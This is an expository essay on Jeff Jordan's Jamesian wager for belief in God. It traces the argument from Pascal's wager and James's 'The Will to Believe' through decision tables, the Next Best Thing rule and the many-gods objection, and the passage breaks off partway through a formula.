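# Jeff Jordan's Jamesian wager for belief in God

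## Pascal's wager and why Jordan rebuilt it

The Jamesian wager is an argument for believing in God that Jeff Jordan, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, defends in *Pascal's Wager* (2006). Jordan claims that when the evidence for and against God's existence is roughly balanced, the benefits that belief brings in this life make it rational to believe. These benefits are mainly greater happiness and a longer life, and Jordan holds that believers would have them even if there were no God.

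The Jamesian wager is named after William James, the American philosopher and psychologist. It was developed in response to problems with an older argument by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, found in the notes published as the *Pensées*. Pascal argued that belief is the best bet for someone who cannot know whether God exists. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning pragmatic because it appeals to what a belief would do for the person who holds it. In *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998), Jordan distinguishes between a proposition that is rational to believe and the act of getting oneself to believe it, which may be rational even when the evidence is thin. Since hardly anyone can believe on command, wagering for God means taking steps, such as attending Mass, in the hope that belief will follow.

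### The bet and its arithmetic

Pascal's reasoning was an early piece of decision theory, the study of rational choice. A choice can be set out in a table with a row for each thing a person might do and a column for each way the world might be. Each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the person values that outcome. If the person also assigns a probability to each column, an act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities in its row, each multiplied by its column's probability. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

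A bet can be worth taking even if you will probably lose it. In Internet Infidels' *Introduction to Section Four* (2008), written for a debate between Jordan and the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg, Paul Draper gives the example of an opponent who pays you $1,000 if the next card from a full deck is a club and collects $100 from you if it isn't. Only a quarter of the cards are clubs, but a quarter of $1,000 is $250 and three quarters of $100 is $75, so the bet is worth $175 on average, while refusing it is worth nothing.

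In a decision under uncertainty, a person knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for the states. They can still have reason to prefer one option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a magician's coin that might be fair, biased or two-headed. A bet on heads pays $2 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, while a bet on tails pays nothing if it lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Heads is the better bet whatever the coin is like. Jordan's own wager is also a decision under uncertainty, and for it he proposes the Next Best Thing rule, under which middling outcomes can decide between options whose best and worst outcomes are tied.

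Pascal's notes contain several arguments, some with probabilities and some without. The one that most philosophers mean by "Pascal's wager", here the canonical wager, has this table:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The symbol ∞ stands for salvation, an endless and perfectly happy life. The three f's are finite values, and it does not matter what they are. Let *p* be the probability that God exists. Then:

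Wager for God: p·∞ + (1−p)·f₁ = ∞

Wager against God: p·f₂ + (1−p)·f₃ = a finite number

The top line is infinite because any positive number times infinity is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount makes no difference. So wagering for God is the better bet as long as *p* is above zero, whether it is a half or one in a billion, and the person doing the sum doesn't need to look at the evidence any further.

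### What infinity does to the sum

The many-gods objection is that Pascal's argument cannot recommend belief in one god if other possible gods set other conditions for salvation. Pascal's table has columns only for the Catholic God and for no god, but other gods are possible, and some of them might offer an infinite reward on different terms. Denis Diderot made this complaint in the eighteenth century, remarking that an imam could reason in just the same way. A harder case for Pascal is a god who shuts believers out and saves people for withholding belief, perhaps because they were careful with evidence. If this god has any positive probability *q*, adding a column for it puts q·∞ in the bottom row. Wagering against God then also has infinite expected value, so the two rows tie.

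The second difficulty is that, on the ordinary rule, a 90 per cent chance of an infinite good has the same expected utility as a one-in-a-million chance of it. It therefore does not help to reply that Pascal's God is far more likely than the god of the sceptics.

Antony Duff and Alan Hájek argued that this objection undermines the whole argument. Suppose that a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin-tosser's expected payoff equals that of the devout. The same holds for someone who will wager for God only if a lottery ticket wins. It even holds for someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger, since there is some small chance that hamburger-eaters end up as believers. Every option has the same infinite expected payoff, so Pascal's premises no longer give anyone a reason to choose one over another. Some philosophers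 respond by amending the decision rule, for instance to favor the more probable of two infinite prizes. That amendment is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic of the canonical wager.

### James and the right to believe

James's essay "The Will to Believe" (1896) argued against W. K. Clifford, a British mathematician who had told the Metaphysical Society in 1876 that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone ..." (quoted in Oliveira, *Clifford, William Kingdon*). Clifford worried that even if one unsupported belief may do little harm, people who get used to believing without evidence become credulous, and a credulous society loses the habit of testing things.

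James thought a person might let hopes and needs decide what to believe only under certain conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* sets out. (Jordan's name is on the notes to the entry's 2018 version, so this reading of James is probably close to the one behind the wager.) The choice must be live, meaning that the person could really believe either side. It must be forced, meaning that the person cannot avoid it. It must also be momentous, meaning that the chance may not return, the decision is hard to reverse, or something important depends on it. Finally, neither evidence nor argument may settle the question. Where the evidence favours one side, James wanted people to follow it.

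Within those limits, James thought Clifford's rule was a bad one. It puts avoiding error above everything else, so people who follow it may miss some truths altogether. For example, a joint venture succeeds only if its members trust one another before they have proof that the trust is deserved, so here the belief helps to bring about the fact. Similarly, someone who waits for evidence of friendship before being friendly may never get any. James suspected that evidence for God might likewise stay out of reach "unless we met the hypothesis half-way."

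Allen Wood has objected that every rule restricting belief, including James's own, might shut out some truth, so this can't be a special fault in Clifford's. The encyclopedia's answer is that James objected to shutting out two specific classes of truth, those that depend on prior belief and those whose evidence comes only to believers. That seems right as a reading of James, but it leaves open whether truths about God belong to either class. We know that friends respond to friendliness, but whether God would do the same is part of what is in question.

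The same entry has a blunter argument against Clifford. In it, extraterrestrials abduct him and threaten to destroy humankind unless he acquires a belief for which he lacks adequate evidence. They give him pills that produce the belief for 24 hours. Clifford would surely do no wrong by swallowing them. So the duty to follow the evidence has exceptions, at least when the survival of humankind is at stake. The example doesn't show whether a somewhat happier life would also justify an exception.

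According to James, religion affirms that "the best things are the more eternal things" and that we are "better off even now" if we believe this. He concluded that a person *may* accept theism. Jordan wants the stronger conclusion that, under the Next Best Thing rule, a person should choose belief.

### Benefits that do not wait on the truth

The words "even now" could refer to either of two kinds of benefit, and Jordan's argument needs the second. A person gets the truth-dependent benefits of a belief, such as Pascal's heaven, only if the belief is true. Truth-independent benefits come from the believing itself. For example, a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* argues that religion, however corrupt, is better than none because it supports morals, and that argument would hold even if God did not exist.

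The present benefit that James attributes to belief could depend on God's existence or be independent of it. Believers can benefit from having begun a relationship with God only if God exists, but they could have the zest for life and calmer temper that James described in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) either way. Feezell takes the Jamesian benefit to hold whether or not God exists, and lists trust, hope and optimism among its forms. But according to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some commentators read "The Will to Believe" as a truth-dependent argument. Jordan's wager is Jamesian on the truth-independent reading. It has to be, because the state of the world that decides it is naturalism, Jordan's word for there being no god of any kind, and nobody in that state can receive a benefit that depends on God.

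Near the end of his notes on the wager, Pascal also promises that the believer will "gain in this life", becoming faithful, humble and generous and losing only "poisonous pleasures". If he is right, wagering for God has the best outcome whether or not God exists, so on Pascal's own decision table it is no longer a gamble. Jordan (2005), in *Pascal's Wagers and James's will to believe*, treats this neglected version as a forerunner of the Jamesian argument and holds that it avoids the many-gods objection. This version depends on the claim that belief is beneficial in this life, which Pascal asserted without defending.

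### Jordan's route to the 2006 book

Before he turned to happiness in this life, Jordan worked on the problem of infinity in Pascal's wager. His 1998 paper cites his earlier *Pascal's Wager and the Problem of Infinite Utilities* (1993) for the point that subtraction and division are not well defined for standard infinite numbers. This matters when a decision table contains both an infinite gain and an infinite loss. In *Religion and Secular Utility* (2013), Craig Duncan adds to Pascal's table a god who damns believers and saves everyone else, and he counts damnation as infinitely bad. Belief and unbelief then each have an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

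In 1998 Jordan raised the more basic objection that an infinite prize brings the rule of maximising expected utility into conflict with monotonicity, a standard axiom of decision theory. When two gambles have the same good prize and the same poor one, monotonicity requires a rational person to prefer the gamble with the better chance of the good prize. But if the good prize is infinite, both gambles have infinite expected utility, so the rule requires indifference. A Pascalian can't comfortably keep the rule and drop the axioms, because the axioms justify the rule. Long-run averages can't justify it instead, since nobody makes this bet many times.

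The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had suggested rebuilding the wager with the hyperreals, number systems that include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities that obey the normal laws of arithmetic. Jeff Jordan was wary because the hyperreals would require a nonstandard decision theory, and Pascal's argument is for ordinary people to use. He borrowed Judith Jarvis Thomson's advice to "be suspicious of views that would shock your grocer."

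So Jordan advised Pascalians to make the prize enormous but finite. The probability that God exists then matters again, and the argument applies to fewer people. The canonical wager applies to anyone who gives God a probability above zero. Jordan thought the finite version would still apply to agnostics, whether they put the probability at one half or put no number on it. Among atheists who give God some chance below one half, he expected it to apply to the upper third and part of the middle third, but not to the rest.

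Those fractions are a guess about whom the argument would persuade and do not follow from the arithmetic. If belief loses *c* when God does not exist and gains *U* when God does, it has the higher expected value whenever p·U is greater than (1−p)·c, where *p* is the probability that God exists. At a probability of one in ten, *U* must be more than nine times *c*, and at one in a thousand, more than 999 times *c*. An enormous afterlife easily meets the first condition and may well meet the second. Jordan noted that a larger reward lets the wager succeed at a lower probability, so a vast finite heaven can still make some small probabilities decisive, as an infinite one does. But Bartha, writing in 2007, traced the wager's lasting fascination to the infinite reward, so a finite heaven also gives up part of the appeal.

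The Jamesian wager can keep infinite values in its decision table, as Jordan's 2008 version does, because they appear on both sides and the choice depends on the finite benefits of this life. Jordan wanted a pragmatic argument that the many-gods objection could not block. He also wanted one that respects evidence, so it applies only when the evidence for and against God is roughly balanced or indeterminate. In a 2008 review of the book in *Mind*, Duncan reports that Jordan defends a "defeasible evidentialism", on which belief should normally follow the evidence but practical reasons can be legitimate. Under the canonical wager, a person with strong evidence against God should still believe as long as the evidence leaves any chance that God exists, but the Jamesian wager does not apply to that person.

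Jordan still defends Pascal's wager, however, and three of the book's seven chapters answer objections to it, including the many-gods objection. He concludes that the wager keeps an "ecumenical use" because it favours adopting one of the actual religions over atheism or agnosticism, even though it cannot pick out which one. He considers the Jamesian wager stronger because it is meant to work even for readers who are not persuaded by his replies to those objections.

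## The argument step by step

The Jamesian wager rests on the Next Best Thing rule, which Duncan reports from pages 14 and 15 of Jordan's book. In a decision under uncertainty, the rule makes an option *x* the rational choice if three conditions hold:

1. The worst outcome of *x* is at least as good as the worst outcome of every rival option.
2. The best outcome of *x* is at least as good as the best outcome of every rival option.
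3. In all other cases, *x* has a better outcome than its rivals.

Duncan writes that it is then "rational to choose" *x*, which could mean only that choosing *x* is permissible. According to *Jeffrey Jordan*, an Internet Infidels page summarising his 2008 debate essays, a person who has to decide without evidence that tips the balance *ought* to choose such an option. Jordan needs this stronger wording because an agnostic could agree that belief is permissible and still remain agnostic.

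With the rule in place, the Jamesian wager runs as follows:

1. The evidence for and against God's existence is roughly balanced or indeterminate.
2. A person must choose between believing in God, believing in a deviant deity and believing in neither, without probabilities for the states of the world.
3. The best outcome of believing in God is at least as good as the best outcome of the other options.
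4. The worst outcome of believing in God is at least as good as the worst outcome of the other options.
5. Believing in God "has an outcome better than the other available alternatives if naturalism obtains".
6. When an option meets the conditions of the Next Best Thing rule, a person should choose it.
7. When the evidence is tied, practical reasons may legitimately decide what to believe.
8. Therefore, a person should take steps to believe in God.

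The quoted words, from page 28 of the book, state the this-life premise, which Jordan supports with social science research on happiness and lifespan.

### The nine cells

Jordan (2008), in *On Joining the Ranks of the Faithful*, his reply to Schellenberg, sets out the options in this table:

| | God exists | Naturalism | A deviant deity exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | F1 = ∞ | F2 | F3 |
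| Believe in neither | F4 | F5 | F6 = ∞ |
| Believe in a deviant deity | F7 | F8 | F9 = ∞ |

The deviant deity here saves its own believers and people who believe in no god, but not those who believe in God. Each row therefore has one infinite cell, so the best outcomes tie. If the worst outcomes also tie, the choice depends on the middle column. Belief in God is then the best choice if F2 is greater than both F5 and F8.

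Jordan gives no values for the worst cells, which are presumably F3, F4 and F7. The simplest assumption is that all three are equal, because losing salvation is equally bad whichever god withholds it. The argument still works under some other assumptions. If the deviant deity let believers in God die as they would under naturalism, F3 would equal F2, and belief in God would have the best worst outcome in the table. But if the deviant deity punished believers in God more harshly than God punishes anyone, F3 would be the lowest value, and belief in God would fail the first condition of the rule, however happy believers were in this life.

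Duncan's table avoids this difficulty because it has −∞ in every losing cell. If all infinite losses count as equally bad, the worst outcomes must tie. The problem of ∞ − ∞ doesn't arise, because the Next Best Thing rule compares outcomes without adding them.

F2 is harder to compare with F8 than with F5, because there is much less research on non-Western religions than on Judaism and Christianity. Jordan answers that the decision is forced, so failing to decide is in practice the same as choosing one of the options. He compares it to choosing a treatment for a sick child. If one therapy has some experimental support, it would be irresponsible to pass it over for one that researchers have hardly studied. He therefore gives the less-studied religions a value like that of F5 or F8, below F2, until more information comes in.

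This is sensible advice about medicine, but it doesn't fit the rule very well. We prefer the tested therapy because it is more likely to work, though the untested one might be just as good. The Next Best Thing rule doesn't use probabilities. It requires that F2 actually be greater than F8, and a shortage of studies can't establish that.

### The same choice with finite numbers

Infinite values are not essential to this reasoning. Suppose that salvation is worth 1,000,000 and its loss 0, and that life under naturalism is worth 12 to people who believe in God and 10 to everyone else:

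| | God exists | Naturalism | A deviant deity exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | 1,000,000 | 12 | 0 |
| Believe in neither | 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Believe in a deviant deity | 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

Every row has a best outcome of 1,000,000 and a worst outcome of 0. The remaining outcome is 12 for believers in God and 10 for the others, and the rule favours belief in God because of this two-point difference.

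In *The Sounds of Silence*, another essay from the debate, Jordan calls the Jamesian wager "a dominance argument" and writes that taking steps to believe never leaves a person worse off than any other action. In the usual sense, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Jordan's opening essay in the debate, *Theistic Belief and Religious Uncertainty*, begins with a castaway who lights a bonfire without any evidence that a ship is near. Ignoring the effort, lighting the fire dominates doing nothing, since it may bring rescue if there is a ship and does no harm if there isn't.

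Belief in God doesn't dominate in this way. If a deviant deity exists, the believer in God gets 0 while the others get 1,000,000, and in Jordan's own table the gap is infinite. His claim would be true if the third column were missing, but then ordinary dominance would be enough without the Next Best Thing rule. The claim also holds if it means only that the believer's worst outcome is no worse than anyone else's, but that is a weaker claim because the worst outcomes occur in different states.

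Jordan makes a similar argument about regret. If theism is false, a dead theist will probably never regret believing, while a dead atheist could well regret unbelief if theism is true. This comparison also leaves out the third column, in which a believer who met a deviant deity after death would have as much to regret as an atheist who met God.

Since belief in God does better in some states and worse in others, it matters how likely the states are. A lottery with known odds shows how badly the rule can go wrong when there is information about this. Suppose that a bag holds 100 balls, of which one is red, one is white and 98 are black:

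| | Red (1 ball) | White (1 ball) | Black (98 balls) | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $1,000 | $12 | $0 | $10.12 |
| Ticket B | $0 | $10 | $1,000 | $980.10 |

The tickets tie at the extremes and A pays more on white, so the Next Best Thing rule would favour A, although almost anyone would rather have B. Under the rule, A's prize on red cancels B's prize on black. That is reasonable only for someone who has no idea which colour is more likely, so Jordan limits the rule to decisions under uncertainty. Even a rough ranking of the probabilities can make the rule unsuitable. A person who thought a deviant deity far more likely than God, without being able to give figures, would be in much the same position as someone holding ticket A.

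The rule also depends on how finely the table divides the possible states of the world. In a review of *Pascal's Wager*, Duncan points out that religious belief might cause more social harm than unbelief, through war, intolerance or indifference to suffering. Jordan replies that social science hasn't shown this, but in a decision under uncertainty an unproven possibility still belongs in the table. Suppose we split naturalism into one state in which religion is fairly harmless and another in which it does serious harm, and that belief is worth 12 in the first and 8 in the second, while unbelief is worth 10 in both. Belief no longer has the better outcome in all the remaining cases, so the rule doesn't settle the choice.

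Jordan could recombine the two states and use the average value of belief under naturalism. But he would need to know how likely each state is, and the rule is for people who lack such probabilities. The same problem arises with happiness. Some believers are miserable and some atheists are content, so "12 beats 10" can only be about averages. Jordan therefore has to treat the odds within naturalism as known and the odds between naturalism and the gods as unknown. This is an extra assumption, though not a contradictory one, since researchers can survey believers but have no comparable way to estimate how likely naturalism is.

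### Who is in an evidential tie?

Jordan thinks it reasonable to believe that the arguments for and against God balance, though Duncan doubts that most philosophers would agree. Being unsure about God is not enough for the wager to apply, because someone who is unsure may still lean towards atheism and so not be in an evidential tie. In the Internet Infidels introduction to the debate, Draper writes that the evidence isn't conclusive but may justify leaning in one direction.

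Jordan also allows for two kinds of tie, one in which God's existence is about as likely as not and one in which its probability is indeterminate. The difference matters for his rule because only the second is strictly a decision under uncertainty. A person who puts the probability of God's existence at one half already has a probability for the first column, and knows that naturalism and the deviant deity must share the other half.

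Schellenberg has a different reason to doubt that the evidence could stay balanced. He thinks a perfectly loving God would ensure that everyone open to a relationship with God had enough evidence to believe. If he is right, evenly balanced evidence is itself a reason to think that there is no God. Jordan replies that God might leave the evidence balanced so that people can accept him freely before they believe, as a celebrity who wants true friends might hide her fame.

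Jordan only needs this story to be possible, because he takes Schellenberg to hold that God and balanced evidence cannot exist together. The story answers that claim, but balanced evidence can still count against God's existence without ruling it out. If such evidence is less likely in a world made by a loving God than in a world without one, discovering it should move an undecided person some way towards atheism. Jordan adds that he suspects something like the story is true, but he doesn't argue for this.

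### Evidence and its exceptions

Because the wager is limited to ties, it fits Jordan's defeasible evidentialism. He thinks there are exceptions to what he calls absolute evidentialism, the view that people must believe a proposition if the evidence makes it more likely than not, and must not believe it otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws a related distinction between strong and weak evidentialism. On the weak version, people must believe whatever the evidence adequately supports, but have no such duty when it supports neither side. The Jamesian wager violates strong evidentialism but not weak.

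One of Jordan's examples, which goes back to James, is an Alpine hiker who can survive only by making a dangerous leap. The hiker has no good evidence that the leap will succeed, but confidence would improve his chances. Jordan asks whether anyone could seriously hold that the hiker does something intrinsically wrong by "maximizing his chance for survival", and it is hard to say yes. However, the hiker will die without the leap, and believing that it will succeed makes success more likely, whereas belief in God has no effect on whether God exists.

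Another of Jordan's examples avoids that second difference. Suppose the police accuse your spouse of robbing a bank and, as far as you can tell, the evidence is balanced. Remembering your vow to love and cherish, you keep believing your spouse is innocent, though you would change your mind if more evidence of guilt appeared. Your belief doesn't make your spouse innocent, and few people would call you irrational. But an agnostic, unlike you, has no existing belief to preserve and has made no vow that calls for loyalty.

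The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general argument for such exceptions. Nobody is irrational, all things considered, in doing what morality requires, and morality could require someone to form a belief without adequate evidence. So it could be rational, all things considered, to form such a belief. In one supporting case, with only a small benefit at stake, a doctor is about to lance Jones's boil, and Jones knows that people who expect pain tend to feel more of it. She believes she has a duty to minimise pain, so she gets herself to believe that the procedure will be painless, and it hurts less as a result.

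This is closer in scale to a somewhat happier life than to the rescue of humankind, and Jones seems to do nothing wrong. Still, her belief concerns a few minutes in a doctor's office, while belief in God affects what a person thinks about morality, death and much else. The general argument also doesn't depend on a tie in the evidence. If extraterrestrials threatened to destroy humankind unless somebody acquired a belief that the evidence *refuted*, the duty to acquire it would be just as strong. Jordan therefore needs separate grounds for limiting the wager to ties, and he has two, his respect for evidence and a choice rule that works only without probabilities.

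### Accepting first and believing later

In Jordan's method, a person acquires the belief by first accepting that God exists and then acting on that acceptance. For Jordan, accepting a proposition means assenting to it and using it as a premise in one's deliberations, which a person can decide to do. Believing it means being disposed to feel that it is probably true, which nobody can directly control.

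Acceptance and belief usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. A gambler who has just seen a fair coin land heads seven times in a row may feel that tails must come next. The gambler can't help feeling this, but can refuse to accept that tails is any more likely than heads, and can bet accordingly.

Acting on the acceptance of theism means living as a believer would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this includes changing one's priorities, joining in a tradition's rituals and giving time and money to its causes. The entry draws on social psychology, including cognitive dissonance theory, to support the claim that regularly behaving this way tends to produce the matching beliefs.

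Duncan imagines a man called Al using the same method to form a different belief. Al has equally good evidence for and against being a descendant of Alfred the Great. He likes the idea, so he assents to it. He visits sites connected with Alfred, fills his house with memorabilia and seeks out others who think they are Alfred's descendants. In the end he sincerely believes it, although he has learned nothing new about his ancestry.

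### Is this self-deception?

Schellenberg (2008), in *Jordan's Jamesian Wager*, argues that people who know the evidence is balanced can't come to believe without deceiving themselves. To believe something is to take the world to be that way, without qualification, and he thinks nobody can do this while recognising that the evidence doesn't support it. Wagerers must therefore convince themselves that the evidence is stronger than it is. They will then base further beliefs on this mistake and have to hide its origin from themselves. Schellenberg calls this dishonest, even if they admit to themselves beforehand what they are about to do.

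Jordan replies that a person can believe in God "knowing full well the evidential situation". Feeling that God probably exists differs from feeling that the *evidence* makes God's existence probable. He also argues that the objection applies only to methods that involve self-deception, and that accepting a proposition and acting on it does not. He adds that some self-deception may be harmless, just as it is permissible to deceive burglars by leaving the lights on when you go out.

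Jordan is right that a feeling of probability can differ from a judgement about the evidence, as the gambler's does. But the gambler's feeling is a mistake, and Jordan advises against relying on it, so the example doesn't show that such a belief would be reasonable. His second reply is stronger, because a person can openly decide to accept something and openly go to church. It is still uncertain whether belief produced in this way would last if the believer kept its history in mind, which is partly a question for psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that the most readily available ways of inducing belief, such as attending only to the favourable evidence, all involve a degree of self-deception. A churchgoer could easily slip into one of these.

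Schellenberg also argues that people can get the benefits of belief from faith without belief. To have such faith, they deliberately picture a world in which there is a God or some other ultimate good, assent to that picture and live by it. He expects this faith to bring the same community, optimism and psychological integration as belief, without the dishonesty. He argues that the Alpine hiker, too, can at most have faith and jump, because self-deception takes time and the hiker has no belief-producing pill.

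In the table, people with faith but no belief belong in the row "believe in neither", together with convinced naturalists and people who simply doubt. If they are as happy and live as long as believers, then F5 equals F2 for them and the third condition of the Next Best Thing rule fails, even without counting self-deception as a drawback.

Jordan answers this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He argues that if acting like a believer tends to produce belief, people who build a religious life on hope or some other attitude short of belief will probably come to believe anyway. To prevent this, they would have to hold back from the practices they have committed to. This seems a fair warning to anyone who thinks belief would be wrong. But it also shows that Jordan and Schellenberg differ little in practice, since the faith Schellenberg recommends is almost the same as the acceptance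 with which Jordan's method begins. In a note to *The Sounds of Silence*, Jordan allows that acceptance, or even hope, could be the basis of a commitment to theism. If so, an agnostic could follow most of his advice without ever coming to believe.

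## Rival gods and small probabilities

A decision rule is fanatical if it ranks a tiny probability of a large enough good above any certain modest good. Suppose you can have either a guaranteed comfortable retirement or a one-in-a-billion chance of something more than a billion times as valuable. Under a fanatical rule, you should give up the retirement.

The canonical wager is clearly fanatical, because, as Draper explains in the Internet Infidels introduction, even the smallest chance of an infinite reward makes up for any finite loss. A wager with a finite heaven can be just as fanatical, as Duncan's is in his 2018 chapter *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. He replaces infinity with an "arbitrarily large" finite number, so that heaven still outweighs every earthly good when God's probability is one in ten billion. If the number is too small for that, he picks a larger one. Duncan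 offers this as a faithful model of Pascal's idea that salvation is incomparably good.

Three features of Jordan's position seem to prevent fanaticism. His wager applies only when the evidence about God is tied, so nobody can use it to defend a God they consider wildly improbable. He assigns a probability of zero to gods that philosophers have invented for the sake of argument, and zero times any prize is zero. The rows of his table also share the same best and worst outcomes, so the choice depends on the modest benefits of belief in this life.

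The evidential tie is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it restricts only the column for God. A far less likely deity can still have its own column with an infinite prize. A tie about God may also not extend to the religion a person would join. Jordan defines God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect individual. But Duncan points out that the benefits of belief may come from immersion in a revealed religion such as Christianity, in which case the evidence for Christianity itself would have to be balanced. That is a much stronger claim, since someone could think God as likely as not and Christianity only 5 per cent likely.

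The other two features are alternatives. If the deviant deity has a probability of zero, its column drops out, unbelievers have no chance of an infinite prize, and the infinite value of heaven determines the choice, as it did for Pascal. Jordan similarly notes that if his critics use only actual religions, the unbeliever's infinite prize becomes finite. The resulting argument isn't fanatical for an agnostic, since one chance in two is not a tiny probability. But it is Pascal's wager addressed to fewer people, and it works without any claim about happiness. The Jamesian wager is needed only if the deviant deity stays in the table.

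### Can a possible god have probability zero?

According to Jordan, nearly all versions of the many-gods objection wrongly assume that every logically possible proposition has a probability above zero. It is logically possible that he has no living human body, that there are no human beings and that he never had parents, but he says it would be absurd for him to give any of these claims a probability above zero.

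The usual objection is that if you are certain you had parents, you should see no harm in a bet that pays you nothing if you did and costs you everything if you didn't. Philosophers call a set of bets that you might lose but cannot win a semi-Dutch book. Jordan grants that his view may leave people open to one, but he replies that this matters only if there are bookmakers ready to exploit it. Such a bookmaker would need to be nearly omniscient, so we can be confident that we will never meet one.

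This reply is a little quick, because the objection is that a sensible person would see a reason to refuse the bet, whether or not a bookmaker ever offers it. Jordan reasons in the same way about Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. He believed the conjecture on authority, but he would not accept a bet on it with "everything to lose and nothing to gain", and he concluded that he did not give it a probability of one. By the same test, you give some probability to a god who saves people for avoiding the cracks in the sidewalk if you would refuse to bet everything you have, for no possible gain, that no such god exists. Many people would probably refuse, even if they would accept the same bet on having had parents without hesitation.

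Jordan uses Goldbach's conjecture to answer a different objection, that a person's probabilities should match the objective ones and that only impossible propositions have an objective probability of zero. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its objective probability is one or zero. Yet someone without a proof can reasonably assign it a probability in between. This is a good answer, but Duncan uses the same example to argue for keeping unlikely gods in the table, because even if a certain kind of god is impossible, people who can't prove this should give that god a small positive probability.

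Even if Jordan is right that some possible propositions deserve a probability of zero, he still has to show that invented gods are among them. We have overwhelming evidence that we have bodies and had parents, but no comparable evidence against a god of the sidewalk cracks. His reason, Pasternack (2012) reports in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, is that such gods are "maximally implausible" because no living tradition supports them and no generations of inquirers have examined them. Jordan compares them to the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge, which people properly ignore. But people ignore that possibility because little depends on it. If someone offered you a free bet that paid a fortune if the coin landed on its edge, you would take it.

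Pasternack doubts that a religious tradition's survival for centuries counts for much. Aquinas may have been as able a thinker as Newton, but Newton knew things about motion that undermine Aquinas's argument for a First Mover. The traditional belief that demons spread disease also lasted for a very long time. Besides, an appeal to religious tradition is unlikely to persuade the unbelievers the wager is meant for. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, had already criticised Jordan's earlier attempts to admit only traditional religions.

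Pasternack also wants to exclude invented gods, but by the structure of the decision table. For example, a table can't include a trickster such as Loki, because nobody could say what his worshippers would receive. This test seems fair to both sides, but it doesn't exclude a god who always saves sceptics, since that god's policy is stable.

Jordan (2018), in *The Wager and William James*, lets wagerers limit the decision table to "live hypotheses", the ones they regard as real possibilities. Duncan answers that a person with any evidence for a proposition should give it some probability, whether or not it feels live. This seems right, because whether a hypothesis feels live depends largely on how a person grew up. An agnostic from a secular family might not find the God of Christianity live either.

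### A god who prefers sceptics

The idea of a god who saves people for withholding belief is older than the current debate. Duncan quotes Hume's suggestion that, if God took offence at human folly, only the philosophical sceptics would deserve his indulgence. Duncan also notes that Jordan traces the use of such a god in arguments against Pascal to an 1898 essay by Leslie Stephen.

Duncan argues that this god is no less credible than a Christian God who saves only Christians. He first objects to both on moral grounds, because each denies some people an incomparable good for beliefs they hold innocently. The philosopher Philip Quinn had defended such a policy by arguing that no finite being deserves an infinite reward, so salvation is always a gift and God does no injustice by withholding it. Duncan replies with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child in the class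 except one with red hair. None of the children deserved candy, but the teacher still treated the red-haired child unfairly. Duncan thinks a morally perfect being would probably not act this way, so he puts the probability of either god at no more than a small fraction of 1 per cent.

Scripture gives the Christian God a slight advantage within that narrow range, since no scripture describes a god who saves sceptics. Duncan considers this weak evidence and sets a moral consideration against it. He argues that if a perfect god left people without enough evidence, it would be strange for that god to save only those who believed anyway. Saving only those who respected the lack of evidence would be somewhat less strange, because it would at least reward an intellectual virtue. Duncan concludes that nobody can weigh scripture against this moral consideration precisely enough to say which god is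 more likely.

Jordan could challenge the claim about virtue. If his defeasible evidentialism is correct, a person who believes in God when the evidence is tied has done nothing intellectually wrong. A god who shut that person out would then be as arbitrary as the teacher, and the small advantage from scripture would remain. So Duncan's argument depends partly on Jordan's dispute with Schellenberg about evidence. Even so, Duncan gives reasons to take the sceptics' god seriously, which nobody has done for the god of the sidewalk cracks. That makes it hard to justify giving the sceptics' god a probability of exactly zero.

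Jordan designed the Jamesian wager to survive even if he loses this argument. But Dieringer (2009), in *Is a Jamesian Wager the Only Safe Bet?*, argues that the many-gods objection defeats Jordan's version as well as Pascal's. A simple calculation, not taken from Dieringer, gives one reason to agree.

### Putting probabilities into the table

Recall the finite version of Jordan's table, in which salvation is worth 1,000,000, its loss is worth 0, and life under naturalism is worth 12 to believers in God and 10 to everyone else. Let pG, pN and pD be the probabilities of God, naturalism and the deviant deity, and let H be the value of salvation. Then:

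Believe in God: pG·H + pN·12

Believe in neither: pN·10 + pD·H

Belief in God has the higher expected utility when the difference between these is positive:

(pG − pD)·H + pN·(12 − 10) > 0

If pN is 0.4, the benefits of this life contribute 0.8 to the sum. The contribution from salvation depends on how far apart the two gods are:

| pG − pD | From salvation | From this life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
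| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1,000.8 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.000001 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| −0.001 | −1,000 | 0.8 | −999.2 |

When the gods are equally likely, belief is the better bet because believers are happier, as Jordan says. Unbelief is better if the deviant deity is more likely by one in a million, and belief is better if God is more likely by that much, even if believers are no happier than anyone else. Happiness changes which bet is better only when the two gods are equally likely or the deviant deity is more likely by less than 0.8 in a million. If heaven is worth a billion, that margin shrinks to 0.8 in a billion.

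Duncan derives the same result in a more general form. He compares a Christian-favouring god, with probability pc, and a sceptic-favouring god, with probability ps, and finds that Christian belief has the higher expected utility if and only if

pc − ps > fa / H

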